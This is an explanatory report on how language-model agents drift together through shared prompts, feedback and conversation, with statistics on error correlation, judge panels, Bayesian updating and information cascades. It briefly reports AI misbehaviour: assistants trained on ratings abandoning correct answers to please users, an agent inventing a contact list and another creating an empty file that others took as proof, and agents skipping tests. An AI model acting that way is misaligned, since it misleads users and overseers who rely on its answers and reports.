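# Correlated behavioural drift among language models that share prompts, feedback or conversation history

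## What does it mean for language models to drift together?

A language model is a program that takes a context c and assigns a probability p(y | c) to each possible text output y. The software around it draws one output at random according to those probabilities, so two runs with the same context can produce different answers. The context is everything the model receives before it answers, including the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the system), the conversation so far, notes from a memory store and the results of tools. Changing the context can make an answer more or less likely without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. This dependence of the output probabilities on context is called conditioning.

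An agent is one running instance of a model with its own context, and many agents may run on the same model. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how likely an agent is to do or say particular things. Some drift can occur without outside influence because an agent's context grows as it works. *Agent Drift* (2026), a paper on long-running multi-agent systems, proposes that an agent's outputs become part of its later inputs, so one needlessly wordy reply makes others more likely.

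One agent's output can become part of another agent's context. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, calls the resulting loop mutual in-context learning. In ordinary in-context learning, a model adapts to examples from a fixed outside source. When agents read each other's messages, the source changes too, because each message is a random draw from the sender's current probabilities. An agent with a 55 per cent chance of saying "yes" sends only "yes" or "no". The receiver doesn't see the 55 per cent, and its own probabilities shift towards whichever word was sent.

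### Three channels

The simplest way for models to drift together is through a shared prompt. Suppose a retailer runs two hundred customer-service agents on one system prompt, and an employee adds a line about offering vouchers before refunds. By the afternoon all of them are refunding less, even though they share no chat history.

Shared feedback works more slowly. If users of several writing assistants click "thumbs up" on replies that praise their drafts, and the developer trains the assistants on those clicks, all of them grow more flattering. This training changes the models' weights, whereas a score or a reviewer's comment left in an agent's notes acts only through context. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar finding, that assistants trained on human preferences may give up a correct answer when a user voices doubt, because human raters reward agreement.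 The raters can also be language models, as in the training methods described in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which use models' verdicts as the training signal for other models.

The remaining channel is shared conversation. Suppose four agents are planning a team lunch in a group chat. One happens to name a Thai restaurant, the next discusses its menu, and soon the agents have stopped mentioning the other restaurants.

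Agents on the same channel may move by different amounts, or even in different directions. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how a model's manner of answering shifts when its context opens with the transcript of a long coding session. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted the most, Claude Fable 5.1 shifted less, and GPT-6 hardly shifted at all. The effect of a shared context on an agent depends on the agent's response function, which is the measured probability that it acts in a given way for each context it might be shown.

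### Three meanings of "drift"

The literature uses one word for three things, and a reader who moves between papers can easily go wrong.

Work on deployed agents mostly uses "drift" to mean behavioural drift, but it uses the term loosely. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran two small, older models twenty or thirty times in each setting and describes the variation in their answers as "behavioural drift". Some of those runs repeated the prompt exactly. The context stayed the same in these runs, so variation between the answers is not evidence that the agent's probabilities changed over time.

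In genetics, drift is change in a population that is due to chance. A gene variant can spread or vanish because its carriers happened to leave more or fewer offspring, with no advantage involved. Biologists contrast drift with natural selection, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* notes that they now disagree even about what drift is. Tanaka applies this idea of chance change to language models under the name "memetic drift".

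Mathematicians who study random processes use "drift" in yet another sense. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the drift term is v(x) = ⟨Δ(x)⟩/Δt, the average displacement from position x per unit of time. A separate diffusion term describes the scatter.

The genetic and mathematical senses of "drift" nearly contradict each other, because a process that geneticists call drift can have zero drift in the mathematical sense. In Tanaka's model of a population with no favoured option, for example, the average belief x̄ obeys E[x̄′ | X] = x̄, where X is the present state of all the agents and x̄′ is the average after one more exchange. The expected next average equals the present one, which makes x̄ a martingale.

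In the rest of this report, "drift" on its own means behavioural drift. "Neutral drift" means movement of a population through random sampling alone, and "selection" means movement towards an option that the agents are biased towards, even weakly. "Average movement" means the quantity that mathematicians call drift.

### Starting points and changes

The probability that agent i does some particular thing at time t is pᵢ(t). Two agents have similar starting points if p₁(0) is close to p₂(0). Their drifts are d₁ = p₁(t) − p₁(0) and d₂ = p₂(t) − p₂(0), and these are correlated if they are statistically associated.

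Being alike and drifting together are separate properties, and neither implies the other. Two shopping agents that both recommend the cheaper of two phones with probability 0.7 in March and again in June are alike, but they have not drifted. Another pair might start at 0.2 and 0.6 and both move up or down by the same amount whenever a new review appears in a feed they both read. Their probabilities always differ by 0.4, yet their drift is perfectly correlated. Separate models often resemble each other before any contact, so agreement at one point in time is weak evidence that they move together. A single pair of changes is not much better, since two agents can both move up by chance. An association only shows over many changes, which can be collected across many questions, many weeks or many replicate worlds (separate populations that start identically and each build up their own history).

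The choice of measure also matters, because wording is a poor proxy for behaviour. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, October 2026), coding agents bargained for time on a single shared machine during a series of tasks. Their negotiating strategies changed considerably. Where agents could revise their bids, the prevalence of making and citing their own rules rose from 33 to 73 per cent over three tasks. Where bids were fixed, it fell from 48 to 37 per cent. The phrasing of the agents' private reasoning, compared by its words and three-word sequences, barely changed, although the share of new vocabulary dropped from about 50 to about 12 per cent. Which strategies drifted, and in which direction, also depended on the model.

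### Common cause and influence

If one agent's behaviour A is correlated with another agent's behaviour B, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives the usual explanations: A causes B, B causes A, or something earlier causes both. Hans Reichenbach made the last option precise in 1956. In his formulation, if two simultaneous events occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so that Pr(A & B) > Pr(A) × Pr(B), then there is an earlier event C that makes each more probable and "screens off" A from B. This means that the correlation disappears once C is held fixed: Pr(A & B | C) = Pr(A | C) × Pr(B | C), and likewise when C is absent.

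A common cause is anything that reaches each agent separately, such as a shared prompt or shared training. Influence is a change in one agent caused by another agent's output. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in explaining how groups of agents settle on a wrong answer. Agents can do so through a "structural" pathway, because they share a model, training heritage or prompt, or through a "dynamic" pathway, because they update towards the apparent consensus of the others.

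Distinguishing common causes from influence matters in practice because they have different remedies. Reid and colleagues recommend using a mix of models and prompts to counter common causes. To counter influence, they recommend hiding the other agents' answers during the first response and varying the order in which agents contribute. Hiding answers does not help with a misleading prompt that every agent has already read.

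One of their cases involves both common cause and influence. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the project AI Digest, agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The error spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies, and four of them spent four days searching for the list. o3 influenced Sonnet directly, while any two agents that merely found the file shared a common cause, although that cause was itself another agent's output. Common cause and influence are therefore relations between particular agents.

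### How much correlation a shared thread produces

Common causes can produce a lot of correlation, and the amount is easy to calculate. Let X and Y be the answers of two agents (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let Z be whatever both have read. The law of total covariance splits their covariance into two parts:

cov(X, Y) = E[cov(X, Y | Z)] + cov(E[X | Z], E[Y | Z])

The term E[cov(X, Y | Z)] is the average association that remains when the shared material is held fixed. The term cov(E[X | Z], E[Y | Z]) comes from the shared material, which moves both agents' expected answers up or down together.

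Suppose two agents read the same discussion thread and then answer a yes-or-no question separately. Half of all threads leave both agents with a 0.8 chance of saying yes, and the other half leave both with a 0.2 chance. For any given thread their answers are independent, so the remaining association is zero. Across threads, their chances of saying yes are either both 0.3 above or both 0.3 below the overall mean of 0.5, so their answers have a covariance of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Each agent says yes half the time overall, so each answer has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The correlation between the answers is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

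So two agents that never communicated show a correlation that many people would read as a sign of contact. Both say yes in 34 per cent of cases (half of 0.64 plus half of 0.04), compared with 25 per cent if their answers were independent. In Reichenbach's terms, the thread screens off the excess, meaning that the agents' answers are independent once the thread is held fixed.

The figure of 0.36 also understates how closely the agents moved. If both started at 0.5 before reading, their probabilities both rose by 0.3 or both fell by 0.3, so their drift has a correlation of 1. The answers correlate less because each is a single random draw. If each agent answers the question ten times on every thread, starting fresh each time, averaging the answers reduces the sampling variance from 0.16 to 0.016. The two averages then correlate at 0.09 / 0.106, or about 0.85.

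Influence enters through the other part of the formula, the covariance within each kind of thread. Suppose the second agent also sees the first agent's answer. On a favourable thread, a yes from the first agent raises the second agent's chance of yes to 0.85 and a no lowers it to 0.6. On an unfavourable thread, the corresponding values are 0.4 and 0.15. The second agent's average on each kind of thread is still 0.8 or 0.2, so the influence can't be detected from the averages. But the two agents' answers now have a covariance of 0.04 within each kind of thread, which raises the overall correlation to 0.13 / 0.25 = 0.52. The second agent is still only conditioning on its context, which now includes the first agent's answer.

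An observer who sees the answers but not the contexts has only one number, 0.36 or 0.52, and cannot divide it between the two parts. Dividing it requires a record of what the agents read, or an experiment that changes what they read. Any test for a hidden link between agents has to start with such a record or experiment.

### Agreement as evidence

Joint drift matters mainly because people, and the systems they build, treat agreement among agents as independent confirmation. The Condorcet jury theorem gives a reason to do so. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters are right or wrong independently, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes how this fails for language models when a hidden variable is switched on and makes many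 agents more likely to give the same wrong answer.

The discussion thread can have that role. Suppose it points to the wrong answer one time in four, and each agent is right with probability 0.8 after a good thread and 0.2 after a misleading one. Each agent is then right 65 per cent of the time overall. If the agents' errors were independent, a large majority vote would almost never be wrong. But when they have all read the same thread, a misleading one makes most of them wrong together, so adding more agents cannot bring the vote's error rate below one in four.

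Influence does similar damage in a different way. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that the same share of votes may come from separate assessments or from one early, confident, wrong message that spread through the group. If eight independent agents, each right 80 per cent of the time, all say yes, even odds become 4⁸ to 1, or about 65,000 to 1. If seven of them copied the first, the odds are only 4 to 1.

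Hossain and colleagues measured the loss for language models that judge other models' answers. Their main panel had ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between the errors of any two judges was ρ̄ = 0.21. They convert this into an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

For ten judges, the effective number is about 3.5. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, a test that counted every vote as independent found one system significantly better than another, while a test that allowed for the shared errors did not. The effective number describes how much the panel's average error rate varies, but according to the paper it does not predict how often a majority vote is right. Adding members gains little, because n_eff approaches a limit of 1/ρ̄ as n grows. At the correlation of 0.36 from the thread example, no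 number of agents is equivalent to more than 2.8 independent ones.

The correlation between these judges concerns their starting points, since the measurement did not require them to change. Drift makes the problem harder to track. A panel whose errors were nearly independent in January may have lost much of that independence by June if its members spent the spring reading the same feed or one another's summaries. The January figure will then overstate how much evidence their agreement provides. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) adds that the common source may become harder to recognise as reports are summarised and passed on, while the agreement between them remains easy to see.

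## Why do separate models respond alike to the same prompt?

Two agents that never see each other's outputs can still drift together if they respond similarly to the same change of context. Agent i's response function, rᵢ(c), is the probability that it takes a given action in context c. If the context changes from c to c′, the agent's drift is rᵢ(c′) − rᵢ(c). Agents on the same model have the same response function, so the same change of context shifts their probabilities by the same amount. How closely different models drift together depends on how similar their response functions are. Suppose two models' probabilities never differ by more than 0.05 in any context, and a new instruction moves the first from 0.3 to 0.7. The second must start between 0.25 and 0.35 and end between 0.65 and 0.75, so it rises by at least 0.3.

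Prior similarity therefore gives a baseline for how much correlated drift to expect without any contact between the models. Researchers can't measure a response function over every possible context, but they have compared models across thousands of prompts. Most have looked at mistakes, because two accurate models will agree on many answers simply by being right.

### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards. One, from Stanford's Helm project, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the other, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. On Helm, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same one 60 per cent of the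 time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Pairs of models from the same company matched more often, as did pairs with the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after the analysis allowed for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

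Agreement on wrong answers can easily exceed what random choice would produce, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. Students who had never met might choose the same option for the same reason.

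Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a similarity score that adjusts for accuracy and uses each model's full probabilities instead of only its top choice. They call it CAPA and write it κ_p:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally good. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p̄₁ and p̄₂, and every question has k options, then

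c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1)

Two models might each give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they instead agree with probability 0.75, their score is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of zero means they agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would.

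Goel and colleagues found that CAPA scores rise as models become more capable, which matches the leaderboard result, but part of the rise may come from the questions. CAPA assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly across the incorrect options, so a tempting incorrect option raises the score even when the models are independent. Strong models mostly miss hard questions, and a tempting option or a faulty answer key is more likely to explain those misses.

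### How many opinions is that?

Numerical answers allow a finer comparison because they show how far each model missed and in which direction. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models, an average of 0.77. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but leaving out the 154 questions that all three confidently got right raised the average only to 0.78.

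The effective-number formula that Hossain and colleagues applied to judges also works for forecasters. If n errors each have variance σ² and any two correlate at ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number, n_eff, is the number of independent errors whose average would have the same variance. For three forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77, n_eff is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, so averaging all three is barely better than asking one.

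Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise". The figure of 1.2 fairly describes what averaging gains, but it doesn't show that the models reason alike. An event that nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. If two people forecast tosses of a fair coin by independently writing down random probabilities, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, their errors correlate at 0.86. This is because both errors include the result of the toss, which accounts for 0.25 of each error's total variance of 0.29. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but takes it from earlier research on crowds, not from people answering these 568 questions. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.77 correlation is due to the models themselves.

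Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated the part of an error that belongs to a question from the part that varies between answers. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and collected about 350 answers per model to each. They measured errors in powers of ten and split the error of answer k to question j into three parts:

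e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

The model's overall bias is μ, its additional average error on question j is c_j, and u_jk is the remainder for a single answer. Across questions, the errors of two answers from one model correlated at 0.91, and those from two different models at 0.59. Once the question was fixed, the remainders of different agents running the same model were essentially uncorrelated, at between −0.01 and 0.03. The question thus accounts for the association between agents on one model, much as the discussion thread did in the earlier example. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent.

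Newer models still make correlated errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from nine families and marked each answer right or wrong. The table applies the effective-number formula to the correlations from all three papers.

| Answers compared | Source | Mean error correlation | Number of answers | Effective number |
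|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated estimates from one model | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Forecasts from three models | Spiro | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Estimates from different models | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.59 | 30 | 1.65 |
| Answers to easier benchmark questions | Chen | 0.46 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Answers to a harder benchmark, MMLU-Pro | Chen | 0.38 | 15 | 2.4 |

Even these figures can understate how often models fail together. A common way to represent shared error, given in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), is

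Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

where U is a random factor common to all models, ξ_j is random noise belonging to model j, and the model errs when Z_j crosses a threshold. Chen fitted a model of this kind to 67 models' answers to a set of mathematics problems. It predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1 per cent of the problems. They failed together on 5.2 per cent, or 17 of 330. Seventeen is a small count, but the excess suggests that some problems defeat every model at once, which an average over pairs cannot reveal. A majority vote can't rescue those cases, because no model has supplied the right answer.

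### Where the likeness comes from

Spiro suggests three causes: training on much of the same public text, later training on similar human preferences, and similar architectures. No experiment covered here separates them. The best clue is the comparison within and between model families. In Chen's pool of models, errors on the easier questions correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On the harder questions, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a wider gap, 0.67 against 0.53, for 17 models that handle both images and text. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear family difference. Sharing a developer seems to raise the correlation, but most of it remains between models from different developers.

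Separate models may respond alike partly because they absorbed human biases from their training text. Spiro found that the models' pattern of errors across topics correlated at 0.87 with that of human forecasters before the release of ChatGPT. But the comparison covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence.

Other similarities are harder to trace to a source. All 15 models that answered Fermi problems overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if drawn towards about two million. Yet this tendency explained a median of only 17 per cent of how the models' average errors varied between questions. Faulty answer keys also seem to explain little, since removing the suspect questions changed the average error shared across models by about 5 per cent.

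### Questions without a right answer

When a prompt has no right answer, researchers have to compare the content of the responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They converted every response into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

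For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. These pairs mostly answer different prompts, so they differ in topic, vocabulary and format. The current version of the paper says that these pairs are not a matched baseline.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison using responses from 43 of the models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They paired responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of the same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*. Much, but not all, of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt.

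Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 more recent models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. Nobody has a reliable set of human answers to the same prompt, so it is unknown whether the models' responses are unusually uniform. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and the models may simply reflect what people write.

Across 12 topics, the most effective rewordings of the prompt, such as asking for a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of classifiable answers. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

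### When the context grows

The figures so far compare models at their starting points, but they are also relevant to drift. If two models' errors correlate at ρ across questions, and one randomly chosen question replaces another, the changes in their errors also correlate at ρ. Taking differences between independent questions doubles the covariance and both variances, so the correlation stays the same. But swapping the question is a drastic change of context, and in practice an agent more often gets a similar question after its context has grown.

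Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question x in an empty context and again after they had accumulated context c. They measured the shift in the models' answers y from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c). They also tested behaviour by giving models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position.

The size of the shift depended on the model and the kind of context. After ten rounds of debate with another model about safety and moral dilemmas, GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 per cent. After reading long political texts, GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent, Claude 18.4 per cent and Grok 4 27.2 per cent. Reading is the cleaner test of a common cause, because a debate partner's messages depend on what the model says. Outputs are sampled randomly, so some answers might have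 changed if the same question were simply asked again. This makes the smallest shifts, such as GPT-5's 1.7 per cent after web research, hard to interpret.

The stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude changed mostly in the early rounds when another model tried to persuade them, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Measuring only agents' stated positions could therefore miss part of their drift or give the wrong timing for it.

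*ContextEcho* isolates the effect of real working context more carefully. Its harness copies a coding session up to some point, asks the copy a question such as which programming language it prefers, and then discards the copy so the question cannot affect the original. It then repeats the question after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it keeps to the usual assistant manner, and the drift gap is the filler score minus the session score. Any loss of that manner caused by length alone should appear in both scores and cancel out.

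Across 23 models given the same session, the gap ranged from −0.15 to +1.00. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap near zero, although Anthropic makes both. Neither a model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the gap well. In the September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20.

In a larger set of 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first of ten checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction, in which the software replaces old conversation with a summary, changed the gap by only −0.03 on average. The absolute size of the shift is uncertain. Judges from five model families disagreed even about whether the average gap was positive or negative, although they all placed Haiku and GPT-5.5 above Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

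Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, likewise found no steady build-up. They ran three open-weight models through conversations in which each had to keep to a goal, and compared the models with GPT-4.1 reading the same history. At each turn they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two models' probabilities for the next piece of text. This is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They then fitted the change from one turn to the next:

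D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b·D_t + noise

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above D* = −a/b and rise when it is below. For example, if a = 10 and b = −0.5, D* is 20, and a divergence of 12 moves to 16, then 18, then 19. The estimated D* for Llama 3.1 8B was 20.4, and reminding the model of its goal lowered it to 17.6.

The conversations were short, about ten turns or fewer, and a negative b is weak evidence of a force that restores the model's behaviour. If the divergence D bounced at random around a fixed level, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fit would still give a negative b. A steady D shows that the two models are not moving further apart, but they could still be drifting together, because both read the same growing history.

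### Many agents with the same context

Suppose a company runs 200 coding agents on one model, and a shared set of notes raises each agent's chance of skipping a test from 0.10 to 0.25. The expected number of agents that skip it rises from 20 to 50. Each agent samples its own output, so the actual number will vary by about six either way, but this variation does not cancel the shared increase. A platform-wide change of instructions works the same way.

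If half the agents run on a model that ignores the notes, the expected number rises only to 35. A simple description of this is dᵢ = bᵢs, where dᵢ is a model's drift, s is the pull of the context and bᵢ is the model's sensitivity to it. Models with positive sensitivities drift in the same direction by different amounts, while a model with a sensitivity near zero barely drifts and one with a negative sensitivity drifts the other way. The debate and reading results show that sensitivity also depends on the kind of context, so two models that drift together in one setting may diverge in another. The end states of long conversations between models also differ by model.

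Models seem to respond more uniformly to direct instructions than to material they have merely read. The 23 models in *ContextEcho* reacted very differently to the same coding session, but one short reminder that they were AI assistants without preferences brought nearly all of them close to the top of the scale. Using several models may therefore protect less against a bad system prompt than against the side effects of a long conversation history.

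Agents may drift alike even without sharing a text. Sessions unrelated to the original one and shuffled versions of real sessions shifted the models' manner by comparable amounts, while contexts without real content did not. Two agents working for different companies on unrelated code could drift in the same direction because both have been programming all day.

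## How far should a model move when it reads another model's answer?

A model may be right to shift when its context grows, because another model's answer may carry information. Bayesian updating gives a benchmark for how large the shift should be. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possibility, and these probabilities are called the prior. It multiplies each one by how likely the new message would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are called the posterior.

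Suppose an agent has to predict whether the next message in a thread will say "A" or "B", and has no idea how often the thread's authors say either. The Dirichlet (1,1) prior represents this ignorance by treating every long-run share of A's, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Updating then reduces to counting. After n_A messages that say A and n_B that say B, the agent's probability for another A is

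P(next is A) = (1 + n_A) / (2 + n_A + n_B)

With a Dirichlet (1,1) prior over two options, the agent's predicted probability of A is 1/2 before it has read anything, 2/3 after it reads one A and 3/4 after two. Each 1 in the prior works like a message the agent has already read. With a Dirichlet (10,10) prior, the first A moves the prediction only from 0.50 to about 0.52. The right size of shift therefore depends on how much evidence the agent already had.

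Every agent with the (1,1) prior that reads this A moves up by one sixth. Bayesian updating therefore requires correlated drift from a shared message, so such drift is not in itself a sign of error.

### The Pólya urn

Now suppose that each agent in turn reads the whole thread and also adds an answer, choosing A with a probability equal to its prediction. The thread then behaves like a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If red stands for A, the share of red balls always equals the prediction in the formula above.

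Early draws matter most. The first draw moves the red share by one sixth, but after 99 draws the urn holds 101 balls and the next draw moves the share by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. If the first ball drawn is red, the expected final share rises to 2/3, and red has a 3/4 chance of ending up in the majority. In a thread that works this way, the answer that happened to come first will probably still lead after a thousand messages.

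Any two answers in such a thread have a correlation of 1/3. Both are A with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, compared with 1/4 for independent answers, so their covariance is 1/12. Dividing this by the variance of each answer, 1/4, gives 1/3. The first and hundredth answers correlate as strongly as the first and second because the probability of a sequence depends only on how many A's and B's it contains, a property called exchangeability.

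When answers are exchangeable, no number of recorded answers can show whether the agents influenced each other or shared a common cause. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) cites a theorem by Bruno de Finetti under which an exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as independent draws at a fixed but unknown rate. Agents that influence each other through a Pólya thread therefore produce the same statistics as agents that never communicate but share a rate of saying A, picked at random for each thread.

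### A direction that nobody can foresee

Suppose the thread contains a single A, so the agent's probability that the next message is A is 2/3. Another A would raise this probability to 3/4, and a B would lower it to 1/2. By the agent's own probabilities, the expected next prediction is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as the current one, so the prediction is a martingale. This holds generally because an agent with grounds to expect that the next message will raise its probability already has grounds to raise it now.

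If the same thread were run a thousand times, the agents would move together within each run, perhaps up to 0.9 in one and down to 0.2 in another, but the average across all runs would stay at 1/2. Conditioning on each other's answers should therefore produce correlated shifts within a run, in a direction that no one could predict in advance.

This holds only if messages arrive with the probabilities that the agent assigns to them. Suppose an outside source sends message A 90 per cent of the time, and the agent starts with a prediction of 1/2 for A. Its expected prediction is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.63, after one message and 10/12, or 0.83, after ten. Anyone who knows the source can predict this rise, but the agent cannot, even though it updates correctly. If a thousand agents read that source, their predictions would rise together in nearly every replicate world. Movement in the same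 direction across worlds could therefore come from biased updating or from unbiased agents reading a slanted source.

Enough messages may correct a misjudgement like this. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, uses a condition from economics called a "grain of truth", which requires an agent's prior to give some probability to the way the others actually behave. If it does, the agent's predictions eventually become accurate. But an agent that has ruled out copying may never discover that the messages it reads are copies, however many it reads.

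### Counting copies as evidence

Judging whether others are right requires knowing how reliable they are, which is different from predicting what they will say. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. A reader who starts with even odds and sees one "yes" should multiply the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, which gives a probability of 0.7. If four more agents repeat that answer without checking it, the probability should stay at 0.7, because they would have repeated the answer whether it was right or wrong.

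A reader who treats the five answers as independent multiplies the odds by 7/3 five times, which gives odds of about 69 to 1, or a probability of 0.986. The reader expects to be wrong in about one such case in seventy, but is actually wrong in three out of ten.

After the first yes, the reader puts the chance that a second independent source will agree at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but a copy always agrees. Anyone who knows about the copying can therefore predict that the reader's confidence will rise through 0.84, 0.93 and 0.97 to 0.986. Every other reader of the thread who mistakes the copies for independent sources will go through the same steps.

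Even a slight suspicion of copying reduces the error considerably. Suppose the reader sees a 10 per cent chance that the last four messages are copies of the first. If yes were correct, five independent sources would all say yes only 17 per cent of the time, but a source and its four copies would do so 70 per cent of the time. Unanimity is therefore evidence of copying, and it raises the reader's probability of copying from 10 to 39 per cent. After all five messages, the probability that yes is correct is 0.87. It would be only 0.74 if the reader had started with a 50 per cent chance of copying.

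Agreement can also be weak evidence when nobody miscounts the evidence. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of what economists now call information cascades. People choose between two options in turn. Each has a private clue and can see the earlier choices, but not the clues behind them. Suppose each clue is right with probability 0.7, and people whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own clue. The first two choices then reveal the first two clues. If both point to A, they outweigh a third person's clue for B, so the third person chooses A whichever clue they have. That choice reveals nothing about the third person's clue, so the fourth person is in the same position, and everyone from then on chooses A.

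The first two clues are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. If they disagree, they cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The cascade therefore settles on the wrong option with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 0.155. Even if a thousand people follow, the probability that they are right is still only 0.845, as it was after the first two matching choices.

This kind of cascade depends on people always choosing the option they think is more likely. Language models usually sample their answers, so an agent that gives A a probability of 0.9 will say A more often than one that gives it 0.6, and their answers continue to carry information. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models* (Deshpande, Mossel and Sohn, 2023) analyses agents that each start with a private signal, then repeatedly draw an answer from their posterior and send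 it to their neighbours. On any connected network, the agents come to agree. Under mild conditions, they also reach the posterior they would have had if they had pooled all their signals. They still reach the correct average when they exchange only yes-or-no messages.

This works only if the agents know who is talking to whom and how the others arrive at their answers. Their private signals must also be independent given the truth, which is doubtful for language models because they share errors.

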